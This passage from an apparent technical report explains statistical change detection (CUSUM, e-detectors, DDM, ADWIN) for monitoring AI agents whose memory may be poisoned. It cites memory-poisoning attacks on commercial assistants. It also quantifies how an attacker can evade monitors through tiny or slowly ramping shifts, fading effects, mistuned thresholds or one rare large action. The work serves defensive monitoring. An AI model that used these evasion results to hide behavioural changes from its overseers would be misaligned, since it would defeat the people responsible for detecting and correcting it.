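Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many succeeded. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviors it had seen in its own Copilot stopped after it added protections. The 31 companies in Microsoft's count are the ones that sent the prompts, though Ahad and colleagues cite them as organizations that keep retraining their models while an attack continues.

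Some evidence suggests that real products are vulnerable to more sophisticated attacks. Pulipaka and colleagues took 25 attacks that had worked in their experiments and tried them on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi did in 22. Because the researchers picked attacks that already worked and tested only whether the assistant saved the memory, the results are weak evidence of how often such an attack would harm a user.

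The companies' method also differs from most of the laboratory attacks in how it delivers the text. MPBench assumes that an attacker can't send messages as the user, but a link that fills in the user's request does almost exactly that. A record of the memory's origin might then list the user as the source.

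## How fast can a monitor notice a change, and at what rate of false alarms?

Once an agent acts on a planted note, a monitor can look for the effect in the agent's behavior. The unknown moment when the behavior changes is called the *change point*, and statisticians have studied this kind of problem since the 1950s. Their theory relates the delay before an alarm to the rate of false alarms. If the vendor's share of the purchasing assistant's orders rises from 20% to 30%, and the owner accepts one false alarm in 500 days, the delay under this theory is about 16 days. That calculation assumes steadier behavior than most agents show, and monitors tested on language models have performed much worse.

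### How much one order reveals

Suppose each order has a 20% chance of going to the vendor before the change and a 30% chance after it. The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is its probability after the change divided by its probability before. The ratio is 0.30/0.20, or 1.5, for an order that goes to the vendor, and 0.70/0.80, or 0.875, for one that goes elsewhere. An order to the vendor is mild evidence that the change has happened, and any other order is weaker evidence that it hasn't.

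The ratios of independent observations multiply, so it is easier to take their logarithms and add them. An order to the vendor then scores +0.405 and any other order −0.134. The average score per observation after the change is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), written *D*:

$$D = \sum_x f_1(x)\,\ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

Here *f*₀ gives the probability of each outcome before the change and *f*₁ the probability after it. For the purchasing assistant,

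$$D = 0.3\,\ln\frac{0.3}{0.2} + 0.7\,\ln\frac{0.7}{0.8} \approx 0.028.$$

*D* is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and the more they differ, the larger it is. The average score is about −0.026 before the change, so the total score tends to fall until the change and rise afterwards.

### Adding up the evidence

A simple running total would be a poor detector. After 10,000 normal orders it would stand at about −257, and it would take more than 9,000 orders at the new rate just to get back to zero. In 1954, the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a method that avoids this, now called *CUSUM*, for "cumulative sum". It resets the total to zero whenever the total becomes negative:

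$$W_n = \max\left(0,\ W_{n-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}\right), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

The monitor raises an alarm when *W* reaches a threshold *b*. The table follows *W* through ten invented orders.

| Order | Goes to | Score | *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | another vendor | −0.134 | 0 |
| 2 | this vendor | +0.405 | 0.405 |
| 3 | another vendor | −0.134 | 0.271 |
| 4 | another vendor | −0.134 | 0.137 |
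| 5 | another vendor | −0.134 | 0.003 |
| 6 | another vendor | −0.134 | 0 |
| 7 | this vendor | +0.405 | 0.405 |
| 8 | this vendor | +0.405 | 0.810 |
| 9 | another vendor | −0.134 | 0.676 |
| 10 | this vendor | +0.405 | 1.081 |

Four orders to other vendors cancel the evidence from order 2. Three of the last four orders go to this vendor, and the total climbs. It is still far from the alarm threshold, which is about 9.2 if we allow one false alarm in 10,000 orders. Reaching that threshold from zero would take 23 orders in a row to the vendor. In practice, the alarm comes from a slight excess that persists over hundreds of orders.

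### The shortest possible delay

The delay depends on when the change happens and on what came before it. If *W* is at 5 when the share rises, the alarm comes sooner than if *W* is at zero. In 1971, Gary Lorden proposed judging a detector by its average delay when the change comes at the worst moment, after the worst possible history. He compared only detectors whose *false alarm time*, the average number of observations between alarms when nothing has changed, is at least some value γ.

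This standard suits a monitor that has to deal with attackers. In their tutorial *Quickest Change Detection*, Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) explain that Lorden's worst case is the delay against an adversary who sees every observation and picks the moment of the change accordingly. A milder standard assumes an adversary who knows how well the detector performs but can't see the data. A vendor who sees only its own sales would be somewhere between the two. CUSUM has the same worst-case delay under both standards. Its delay is longest when the change comes while *W* is zero.

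Lorden proved that CUSUM comes as close as possible to the shortest worst-case delay when false alarms are very rare. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's standard at any rate of false alarms, provided that the observations are independent and both sets of probabilities are known. The delay follows a simple law:

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{D}$$

Each observation after the change adds *D* to the total on average, and a threshold of ln γ is enough to keep the false alarm time at γ or above. The monitor therefore needs about (ln γ)/*D* observations to detect the change.

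At 20 orders a day, one false alarm in 500 days is one in 10,000 orders. The logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21, and dividing that by 0.028 gives a delay of about 327 orders, or 16 days. If the vendor's share rises to 40% instead of 30%, *D* is about 0.105 and the delay falls to 88 orders, or between four and five days. Reducing false alarms to one in 100,000 orders adds only about 82 orders to the delay in the 30% case.

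The law becomes accurate only as false alarms become very rare, and in this example it sets the threshold higher than necessary. At a threshold of 9.21, false alarms would come about once every half a million orders. An owner who is sure of the 20% could use a simulation to find the threshold that gives one false alarm in 10,000 orders, which is about 5.3. The delay would then be about 160 orders, or eight days. A rule that judges each day separately does much worse. With a limit of ten orders in one day, false alarms come about every 385 days, and the average delay is 21 days.

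CUSUM also requires the owner to guess the size and direction of the change in advance. If the owner sets it up for a rise to 30% and the share goes to 40%, the alarm takes about 112 orders instead of 88, because the scores don't match the actual change. If the share falls, this version never raises an alarm, so the owner would have to run a second CUSUM for decreases.

### Where agents break the assumptions

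These calculations assume that the owner knows the baseline, that each order is independent of the last, and that the mix of tasks stays the same. None of these assumptions is safe for an agent with memory.

A baseline is only an estimate, and a share measured over 100 orders is easily off by four or five percentage points. If the vendor's normal share is 25% but the owner recorded 20%, the CUSUM scores no longer average below zero in normal operation, and false alarms occur about every ten weeks.

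Independence fails for several reasons. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) points out that users adapt to earlier answers, tools feed their results back into the context, and providers update the models. Storing past solutions also makes an agent more likely to repeat itself. Suppose the purchasing assistant works in batches of five orders and sends each whole batch to one vendor. A batch then contains only as much evidence as one order, but CUSUM counts it five times. With the same threshold of 9.21, false alarms would come roughly once in 1,000 orders. According to Veeravalli and Banerjee, the theory extends to dependent observations, with *D* replaced by the long-run average evidence per observation. But the monitor then requires the probability of each action given everything that came before, and nobody has a model of a working agent that provides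 it.

The owner could keep a separate baseline for each kind of product to allow for a changing mix of tasks, and this can also speed up detection. In the earlier example of the note about printer paper, the vendor's share of all orders rises only to 28%, which takes about 500 orders, or 25 days, to detect. Its share of paper orders rises from 20% to 100%, which takes six orders to detect, or three days at two paper orders a day. This assumes ten product monitors running side by side, with one false alarm in 500 days among them. However, each monitor needs its own baseline, built from two orders a day.

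### Betting that something has changed

Newer methods can work without an exact baseline. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) describes a class of detectors that work like a gambler betting against the claim that nothing has changed.

Suppose the owner can't say that the vendor's normal share is exactly 20%, but is confident that the chance of the next order going to this vendor is at most 25%, whatever has happened so far. A gambler bets on orders to the vendor at odds that would be fair if the chance were exactly 25%. Each order to the vendor multiplies the gambler's money by 0.30/0.25, or 1.2, and each other order multiplies it by 0.70/0.75, or about 0.93. As long as the chance stays at or below 25%, the gambler can't expect to gain. If the share rises to 30%, the money tends to grow.

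Since nobody knows when the change will come, the gambler starts a new game with one dollar at every order. With *L* as the multiplier for the latest order, the total money *M* across all the games is

$$M_n = L_n\,(M_{n-1} + 1), \qquad M_0 = 0.$$

The monitor raises an alarm when the total *M* reaches γ. This limits false alarms because, while nothing has changed, the expected total is never more than the expected number of dollars put in, which is one per order. When the alarm sounds, the total is at least γ, so the gambler has on average put in at least γ dollars, which takes at least γ orders. A process whose expected total is bounded in this way is called an *e-detector*. The orders need not be independent, and the share may vary as long as it stays within the range the owner called normal.

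Shin and colleagues ran such a detector on the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results from 2010 to 2018. They defined normal as losing by at least one point on average and set the false alarm time to at least 1,000 games, which is more than ten regular seasons. They assumed almost nothing else about the scores. The detector raised its alarm in the 2014–15 season, the team's first after its star player, LeBron James, returned.

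A vaguer baseline makes the delay longer, because *D* now measures the distance from the new behavior to the nearest behavior that counts as normal. For the purchasing assistant, that is the distance from 30% to 25%, and *D* drops from 0.028 to 0.0064. By the same law, the alarm takes about 1,440 orders, or 72 days, instead of 16 days. An attacker who keeps the share at or below 25% will trigger an alarm only by chance.

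If the owner doesn't know what the change will look like either, the gambler can split each dollar among several bets, such as one on 30% and another on 50%. The average of several e-detectors is itself an e-detector, so the guarantee still holds. With four equal bets, the best one has to earn four times as much, which delays the alarm by at most about 50 orders when the baseline is exactly 20%. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a survey, notes that the number of bets needed depends on the alarm threshold and on the gap between normal and changed behavior.

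When an owner can't name even a range for normal behavior, a detector can compare each new observation with all earlier ones and bet that it will rank unusually high or low. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, show that older methods of this type can have delays that grow with the square root of γ. The delay of their own method grows with the logarithm of γ, with the same *D* as if the baseline were known. For a γ of 10,000, the square root is 100 and the logarithm is 9.2. The new method achieves this only if the change comes late enough for the detector to learn what is normal. If the change comes early, the changed observations soon outnumber the normal ones, and the detector learns the wrong baseline. The paper also assumes independent observations.

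Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also warn that a detector can have a long average time to a false alarm and still often raise one in the first week, if it otherwise runs for years without one. Their method limits the chance of an early false alarm. With a γ of 10,000, that chance is at most 10% in the first 1,000 orders.

An owner might prefer a stricter guarantee, such as at most a 5% chance of ever having a false alarm. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) proves that any detector that meets such a guarantee must require stronger evidence as time passes, even if both sets of probabilities are known exactly. The detection delay then grows with the logarithm of the monitor's running time, so an attacker gains by waiting.

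*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to text and images, where it is hard to say in advance what to count. Before each new observation, the gambler can revise its guess about what has shifted, using all earlier observations. The gambler can be a language model that proposes yes-or-no questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. The monitor compares the answer for the new observation with the answers for a fixed set of normal examples. The limit on false alarms is guaranteed only as this set becomes very large, but 30 examples were enough in the tests.

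One test used AI-drafted notes from doctors' visits, along with the doctors' edits, from the 60 days before and the 60 days after a known model update. All the monitors that adapted their bets detected the update much faster than those with fixed measures. The language model's questions also showed that doctors less often had to restructure a draft or cut irrelevant material after the update. This describes the change, but Zhou and colleagues caution that it may not be the root cause. Their method assumes independent observations, so it loses one of the main advantages of the original e-detectors.

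### Tests on language models

The signal a real monitor watches largely determines how far it falls short of Lorden's law. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measured this shortfall for a related task, detecting when a model starts to make things up. The monitors watched 33 signals for each token (a word or piece of a word), including text statistics, the probabilities the model gave to its own words, and scores for whether the text contradicted its source. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the shortest delay under Lorden's law was about 1.3 tokens.

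The best monitor, a small neural network that adds up evidence much as CUSUM does, took 11 to 13 tokens. A standard CUSUM that used bell-shaped distributions for the signals took 41. These figures count only the made-up passages that a monitor caught, less than a third of the total. With the misses included, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Itkin traces much of the gap to the network's score, which captured only about 22% of the evidence in the signals and so made the delay about 4.5 times as long. The 1.3-token figure is a rough estimate because it depends on a simplified model of the signals and on a law that is accurate only when false alarms are rare.

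*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested whether a monitor can notice that a model is losing track of a long conversation. In dialogues of 100 turns, three models kept a running record, such as a budget or a warehouse's stock, and answered a question about it at every turn. When the models could rely only on the conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% to about 10% within 20 turns. The monitors could not detect this decline because it began at the first turn, before there was any normal behavior to record.

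Signals that can be measured without knowing the correct answer were misleading. As GPT-4o mini's accuracy collapsed, its repeated answers to the same question became more alike, and its reasoning contradicted itself only slightly more often. The model had settled on a wrong version of the facts and reasoned from it consistently. An agent that trusts a planted memory could be just as consistent.

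Şenol gave the monitors a fair baseline by replacing the conversation history with a correct summary at each turn, which kept accuracy high. He then made the questions harder at set points. He developed the alarm rules on GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to two other models, using 18 changing dialogues and 12 stationary ones for each.

| Rule and signal | Model | Changes signaled | False alarms |
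|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on recent accuracy | Llama-3 70B | 6 of 18 | not given here |
| CUSUM on recent accuracy | Gemma 3 12B | 1 of 18 | not given here |
| Simple limit on coherence | Llama-3 70B | 11 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
| Simple limit on coherence | Gemma 3 12B | 16 of 18 | 3 of 12 |

The accuracy rule counted only alarms within 33 turns of a change. It also requires the correct answers, which the owner of a working agent usually doesn't have. The rule based on coherence, the absence of contradictions between consecutive reasoning steps, doesn't require them, but it raised false alarms in a quarter to a half of the stationary dialogues.

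The design caused part of the failure. The accuracy monitor averaged over 20 turns and then discarded its first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. Şenol later tried a CUSUM without this restriction. For Llama-3 70B, it caught 14 of the 18 changes when tracking accuracy, with false alarms in 3 of the 12 stationary dialogues. It caught only 5 of the 18 when tracking coherence.

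The dialogues were also short for the task. If accuracy drops from 80% to 60% and the owner accepts one false alarm in 2,000 turns, or a false alarm in about 5% of 100-turn dialogues, Lorden's law gives a delay of about 73 turns. Even a finely tuned threshold would need about 40. Şenol's simulations suggest combining many conversations, since several dialogues together provide more evidence per turn than one.

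Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested CUSUM on 2,823 runs of agents that used tools. The monitor watched three groups of signals at each step: a numerical fingerprint of the agent's output, the model's uncertainty about its words, and facts about the action, such as which tool the agent called, how long the call took and whether it returned an error. A small network predicted the next step's signals. It was trained only on healthy runs, so the monitor needed no description of failures in advance. CUSUM added up the prediction errors for each group separately, and the highest of the three totals determined the alarm.

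Dubey caused most of the failures on purpose. Depending on the set of runs, the monitor caught 48% to 100% of cases where the agent repeated itself in a loop, but at most 20% of cases where the agent received the wrong document. Receiving the wrong document is closer to memory poisoning, since the agent goes on working normally with bad information.

In a direct comparison, the monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms in 11 of 63 healthy runs, or 17%. If each day of the purchasing assistant's work counted as a run, that would mean a false alarm about every six days. Simple checks that recomputed the agent's totals from its tool results caught 60% of failures with no false alarms. Adding a check that the agent had made every required call raised this to 96%. Dubey wrote the checks after looking at these failures, but on 120 new runs they still caught 93% with no false alarms.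 Such checks work only where the owner can state what a correct result must satisfy, and recomputing totals would not reveal a preference for one vendor.

The baseline also failed to carry over from one model to another. When Dubey trained the monitor on runs of Qwen2.5 7B and used it on Llama 3.1 8B, it raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs and ranked failed runs above healthy ones only about half the time. Retraining it on healthy Llama runs raised the rate of correct rankings to 88.5%.

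In four of the five sets of runs with abrupt goal changes, the monitor caught 66% to 86% of those changes. But when the goal shifted slowly, each step looked much like the one before, and every monitor that relied on surprise at individual steps missed the change.

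## How small or slow a shift can still be caught?

Dubey's step-by-step monitors missed slow goal changes, and an outsider who wants to stay hidden could shift an agent just as slowly. Adding up evidence over many observations helps catch such shifts, but only down to a certain size. If the owner accepts one false alarm in 10,000 observations, a shift of one tenth of the normal variation takes about 600 observations to detect. If the shift is one hundredth of the normal variation, a real alarm is hard to tell from a false one.

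### When an alarm stops being informative

Suppose the monitor gives each of the agent's actions a numerical score, such as how far the chosen price lies above the cheapest offer. In normal operation the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The change moves the average to δ and leaves the spread the same. The average evidence per observation, *D*, is then δ²/2, so halving the shift cuts the evidence to a quarter.

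For very small shifts, the law that the delay is about (ln γ)/*D* breaks down. With γ at 10,000 and δ at 0.01, it gives a delay of some 184,000 observations, although a false alarm would come after about 10,000 anyway. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, work instead with exact formulas for a CUSUM that watches a continuous signal and raises its alarm at a threshold *h*:

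$$\text{delay} = \frac{h - 1 + e^{-h}}{D}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{e^{h} - h - 1}{D}$$

The owner chooses γ, finds *h* from the second formula and puts it into the first. For δ = 0.1 and γ = 10,000, *D* is 0.005, so *e^h* − *h* − 1 must equal 50. That makes *h* about 4.01 and the delay about 605. The table gives the delay for other shifts, with the same γ and a monitor tuned to the exact size of each shift. For separate observations, such as orders, the results are close approximations.

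| Shift δ | Threshold *h* | Delay (observations) | δ × delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.52 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 7.14 | 49 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 4.01 | 605 | 61 |
| 0.033 | 2.15 | 2,330 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 5,640 | 56 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 9,370 | 9 |

As the shift shrinks, the detection delay approaches the time to a false alarm. At δ = 0.001, the alarm comes after about 9,370 observations if the agent has changed and 10,000 if it hasn't. An alarm for a small shift is also weak evidence of a change. When the total reaches the threshold *h*, the observations since it was last zero are *e^h* times as probable under the change as under normal behavior. This ratio is about 5,000 for a shift of 1 but only 2.4 for a shift of 0.01.

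*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) proves that an attacker can delay detection by making the shift smaller as γ, the required average time to a false alarm, grows. The result covers independent observations, including Gaussian ones. If γ*D* stays bounded, where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions before and after the shift, even the best detector's delay grows in proportion to γ rather than log γ.

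### A limit on the total deviation

An attacker who uses a smaller shift to delay detection also changes less with each action. The last column of the table lists the total deviation before the alarm, which is the shift multiplied by the delay. This total peaks at about 77 units, near a shift of 0.033, and falls for smaller shifts.

In the purchasing example, an order counts as 1 if it goes to the vendor and 0 if it doesn't. At a normal share of 20%, the standard deviation of one order is 0.4, so 77 units come to about 31 orders. To gain that many extra orders, the vendor would have to limit its increase to a share of about 21.3% and wait nearly four months. A vendor that goes straight to 30% gains about 16 extra orders before a finely tuned monitor raises the alarm. A monitor can therefore limit the total harm even when it can't catch the change early.

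The limit depends on how many false alarms the owner tolerates. In these formulas the peak is about 0.77 times the square root of γ. If the owner allows only one false alarm in a million orders instead of one in 10,000, the most a patient vendor can gain rises tenfold, to about 310 orders. Tolerating fewer false alarms adds little to the delay in detecting a large shift, but it helps an attacker who settles for a small one.

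The owner also has to act on the alarm. An owner who dismisses it as false and restarts the monitor gives the vendor another 31 orders. A shift from 20% to 21.3% is also hard to distinguish from an error in the baseline, since a share measured over 1,000 orders is typically off by about 1.3 points.

The limit is not reassuring when one rare action causes all the harm. A planted note might make the assistant send one large payment to an attacker's account. That changes one action in thousands, and the money is gone before any evidence can accumulate. The 77 units measure deviation in the monitored score, which may have little to do with the harm.

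Harm may also grow nonlinearly with the shift or the delay. Ramtin and colleagues (2026) let the harm per observation be a power of *D*. If that harm is proportional to the shift, the worst total grows with the square root of γ, as above. If it is proportional to the square root of the shift, small shifts do relatively more harm, and the worst total grows as γ to the power 3/4.

*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) discusses harm that compounds, as financial losses can. If each observation of delay does 1% more harm than the one before, a delay of 605 observations does as much harm as about 41,000 observations at the initial rate. When the harm per observation grows by a factor β each time, the best detector is a CUSUM that adds ln β to its total at every step.

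### Changes that build up gradually

A preference that grows stronger with each summary doesn't start at its full size. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, extended the theory to such cases. When false alarms are rare, the delay is about the time the accumulated evidence takes to reach ln γ. If the shift grows by *s* with every observation, the evidence from the *i*-th observation after the change is (*si*)²/2, and

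$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(si)^2}{2} \approx \frac{s^2n^3}{6} = \ln\gamma, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \approx \left(\frac{6\ln\gamma}{s^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With γ at 10,000 and *s* at 0.001, the detector needs about 380 observations, and by then the shift has reached 0.38. For the purchasing assistant, the vendor's share has climbed by roughly 15 points in 19 days. Under the same law, a shift of 0.38 from the start would take a third as long to detect. A ramp ten times slower takes only 4.6 times as long to detect, about 1,770 observations, and the shift is then about 0.18. These figures are somewhat pessimistic because the threshold is higher than necessary, as it is with the basic law.

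This detector needs the slope as an input and takes more computation than an ordinary CUSUM. When a shift grows over time, a new observation can make an earlier starting point more likely than the current best estimate, so the detector keeps a window of recent observations and tries every starting point in it. If the slope is unknown, it can also try a range of slopes, and Liang and colleagues show that the delay still follows the same law when false alarms are very rare.

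A change that fades is harder to catch. If the evidence per observation falls in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* counts the observations since the change, the total evidence grows only with the logarithm of *n*, and the guarantee fails. The effect of planted text faded in most of the memory systems that Yang and colleagues tracked, so a monitor that doesn't catch such an attack early may never catch it.

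Adding up evidence also takes several steps, and many agent runs end too soon. Dubey deliberately caused failures in 1,002 runs. When at least nine steps followed the start of the failure, the CUSUM monitor's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher than that of a monitor that judged each step alone. When three or fewer steps followed, it was 9 points higher. Among 771 failed runs from an outside collection, 61% ended within three steps of the start of the failure, and only 7% continued for at least nine. To catch a slow change in an agent with persistent memory, the monitor should therefore carry its total over from one session to the next.

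### A monitor tuned to the wrong size

The delays so far apply when the owner has correctly guessed the size of the shift or the slope of the ramp. For bell-shaped scores and a guessed shift μ₁, CUSUM adds μ₁(*x* − μ₁/2) to its total after each observation *x*. If the actual shift is δ, the average amount added is μ₁(δ − μ₁/2), which is negative when δ is less than half of μ₁. The total then tends to fall even though the agent has changed, and only a run of high scores by chance can set off the alarm. Romano, Eckley and colleagues (2021) warn in *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics* that CUSUM can have almost no power to detect such shifts.

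The next table gives the delays for γ = 10,000, calculated from the continuous-time version of CUSUM.

| Actual shift | Tuned to the actual shift | Tuned to 1 | Tuned to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 73 | 87 |
| 0.3 | 114 | 322 | 152 |
| 0.1 | 605 | 2,820 | 605 |

Overestimating the shift delays detection far more than underestimating it. The monitor tuned to a shift of 1 takes about 2,200 more observations than necessary to find a shift of 0.1, while the one tuned to 0.1 takes only 27 more than necessary to find a shift of 1. Overestimating also weakens the limit on total deviation. An attacker can accumulate about 290 units against the monitor tuned to 1, nearly four times as much as against a matched one.

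The same mistake occurs in agents' own memory systems, many of which count successes and failures to decide whether to keep using an entry. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a counter, if it can't go below zero, is a CUSUM tuned to a change that nobody chose. Suppose a stored solution normally fails 5% of the time. A counter that weights successes and failures equally is then tuned to detect a jump to 95%. If the facts change and the solution starts to fail 25% of the time, successes still outnumber failures, so on average the counter moves away from signalling a change.

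A counter that gives each failure seven times the weight of a success detects this change in about 41 uses, 5.7 times as fast, when it wrongly retires a good entry about once in 160,000 uses. In tests with edited facts, counters modeled on two existing memory systems left about half of 156 outdated entries in use at the end, while a properly weighted rule left 2%. If the owner knows only a range for the new failure rate, Zhou and colleagues recommend tuning for the lower end of that range.

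Alternatively, the monitor can test for shifts of every size at once. An algorithm by Romano and colleagues gives the same result as running a CUSUM for each possible shift, and it can process a million observations in under a second on a common personal computer. Because false alarms would be more likely at the same threshold, it needs a somewhat higher one than a single, correctly tuned CUSUM.

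### How to gain sensitivity

Collecting more observations per day is the simplest way to shorten the delay. At 20 a day, 605 observations take 30 days. If an agent handles 200 orders a day, detecting the same shift takes about five days, with the same limit of one false alarm in 500 days. Recording more details of each order helps less, because those details are rarely independent of one another.

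An owner can also generate observations by giving a copy of the agent the same tasks every day, which keeps the tests out of the original's memory. Repeating the same tasks removes the variation that comes from a changing mix of work, but it can reveal only shifts that affect the topics those tasks cover. A planted note about printer paper will probably not affect a task about office chairs, since Pulipaka and colleagues found that agents seldom retrieved false memories for unrelated requests.

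Halving the noise in the scores doubles a shift relative to normal variation, from 0.1 to 0.2, and cuts the detection delay from 605 observations to about 217. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, gained far more by recording the probabilities for the first token of a model's reply instead of just the token itself. Their probe sends the model a single letter and, repeated hourly, costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, roughly a thousandth of what earlier methods cost. It can detect a single step of further training.

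Chauvin and colleagues used the probe to follow 189 model services for more than four months. It checks the model, not the agent's memory, so it can help rule out a model change but can't detect a planted note. An owner could adapt the idea by asking a copy of the purchasing assistant, with its memory loaded, to name a vendor and recording the probability of each name. This works only if the provider discloses those probabilities, and 23% of the services the team could reach through one large gateway did so.

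If another language model assigns the scores, a change in that judge can look like a change in the agent. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labeled examples. The agent can't affect those scores, so a shift in them suggests that the judge has changed. The method identified the judge as the source of the change in all 60 runs in which the judge had silently moved to a new version.

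Pooling data from many agents helps when they all change together, as they might after reading the same vendor's product sheet. Şenol simulated conversations in which a model's accuracy dropped from 80%. A monitor watching a single conversation could detect the drop within 33 turns in at least 80% of cases only if accuracy fell by about 50 points. Pooling six conversations reduced the drop needed to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10. In tests on real model output, the monitor detected every scheduled change in groups of six conversations. However, only four unchanged groups, two per model, were available to test for false alarms, and the monitor raised a false alarm on one of them.

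When only one agent changes, pooling scores across agents makes the change harder to detect. Suppose an owner runs 100 agents, and a planted note shifts the scores of one of them by 1. The combined score shifts by 0.1, and detection takes about 605 observations per agent. If the owner monitors each agent separately, with thresholds high enough to keep the same overall rate of false alarms, detection takes about 24. Li saw the same effect within a single product, where monitoring each topic separately revealed a mild decline in one topic that an average over all topics never showed.

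*Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data* (2015) analyzes detectors for cases between these extremes. The detectors transform each agent's evidence so that strong signals count for more, then add up the results. This gives the shortest possible delay for detecting shifts in normally distributed scores, though the delay is still relatively long when very few agents have changed.

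## What does research on concept drift add, and what if the new data are hostile?

*Concept drift* is a change over time in the data that a deployed model faces, or in the relation between its inputs and the correct outputs. Researchers have studied it since the 1980s. Spam filters, for example, go out of date when spammers change their wording or users change their minds about what counts as junk. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of more than 130 publications, divides the field into detecting drift, understanding it and adapting to it. Most methods detect drift so that the model can adapt. Adapting keeps a spam filter useful, but it can also lead a monitor to accept an attack as normal behavior.

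### Kinds of drift

*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes virtual drift from real drift. In *virtual drift*, the mix of inputs, *p*(*X*), changes. In *real drift*, the correct answer *y* to a given input *X* changes, which is a change in *p*(*y*|*X*). The survey's example is someone who reads real-estate news while looking for a home. If the news site hires a new editor, the articles read differently, but the reader still wants the ones about real estate. Once the reader has bought a home and starts planning a holiday, different articles are relevant even if the news is the same.

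Drift also differs in how it unfolds over time. The table gives an example of each kind for the purchasing assistant.

| Kind of drift | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual | The mix of inputs changes | The company orders more paper and fewer chairs |
| Real | The right answer to the same input changes | The user now wants paper from another vendor |
| Sudden | The new state replaces the old at once | A new supply contract takes effect on Monday |
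| Gradual | Old and new alternate, with the new more and more common | The user tries a new vendor but keeps going back to the old one for two months |
| Incremental | The change passes through intermediate stages | Each rewritten summary makes a liking for the vendor a little stronger |
| Recurring | An earlier state returns | Every December, the company buys gifts from a vendor it otherwise ignores |

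The definitions of concept drift describe changes in the world around a model. Strictly speaking, the strengthening summary and a planted note don't fit them, because in both cases the user's requests and wishes stay the same and the agent changes. The agent's memory has the same role as a spam filter's training data, so memory poisoning is closer to corrupted training data than to concept drift.

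A monitor that looks only at the inputs will therefore miss a planted note. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes the same weakness in fraud detection. Without knowing which transactions were fraudulent, a detector can't recognize a new kind of fraud if the transactions look statistically like legitimate ones. Fraudsters have to work to make their transactions look legitimate, but an attacker who has planted a note doesn't need to disguise the later requests, because they come from the real user.

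### Two standard detectors

The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, watches a model's error rate. After *i* answers, each marked right or wrong, it computes the share of errors *p* and the standard deviation of that share:

$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}}$$

It stores the values of *p* and *s* from when their sum was lowest. It gives a warning when the current sum reaches *p*<sub>min</sub> + 2*s*<sub>min</sub>, and signals drift when it reaches *p*<sub>min</sub> + 3*s*<sub>min</sub>. From the warning onward, the system saves new examples and trains a replacement model on them, which takes over if a drift signal follows.

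Suppose the purchasing assistant has made mistakes in 5% of its first 1,000 orders. The warning level is then about 6.4% and the drift level about 7.1%. If the error rate on new orders jumps to 15%, the warning comes after about 70 new orders and the drift signal after about 155. After 10,000 orders at 5%, DDM would take about 450 new orders to signal drift from the same jump, because it averages over the whole record and a long normal history dilutes the new errors.

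Gama and colleagues associate the warning and drift levels with 95% and 99% confidence. Those percentages apply to a single check, and DDM checks after every answer, so they don't guarantee any minimum average time between false alarms. The time between the warning and the drift signal gives a rough idea of how fast the change is.

ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", compares older scores with newer ones. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that the user doesn't have to guess how quickly changes will come. It keeps a window of recent scores between 0 and 1. After each new score, it tries cutting the window into an older part with *n*₀ scores and a newer part with *n*₁. If the averages of the two parts differ by at least ε, it discards the older part:

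$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4(n_0+n_1)}{\delta}}$$

The window grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change. (The survey by Gama and colleagues prints a threshold smaller by a factor of √2, for which the standard proof fails.)

ADWIN has two guarantees if the scores are independent. If the average hasn't changed within the window, the chance of a false cut at any one step is at most δ. If the true averages of the two parts differ by more than 2ε, ADWIN makes a cut with probability at least 1 − δ.

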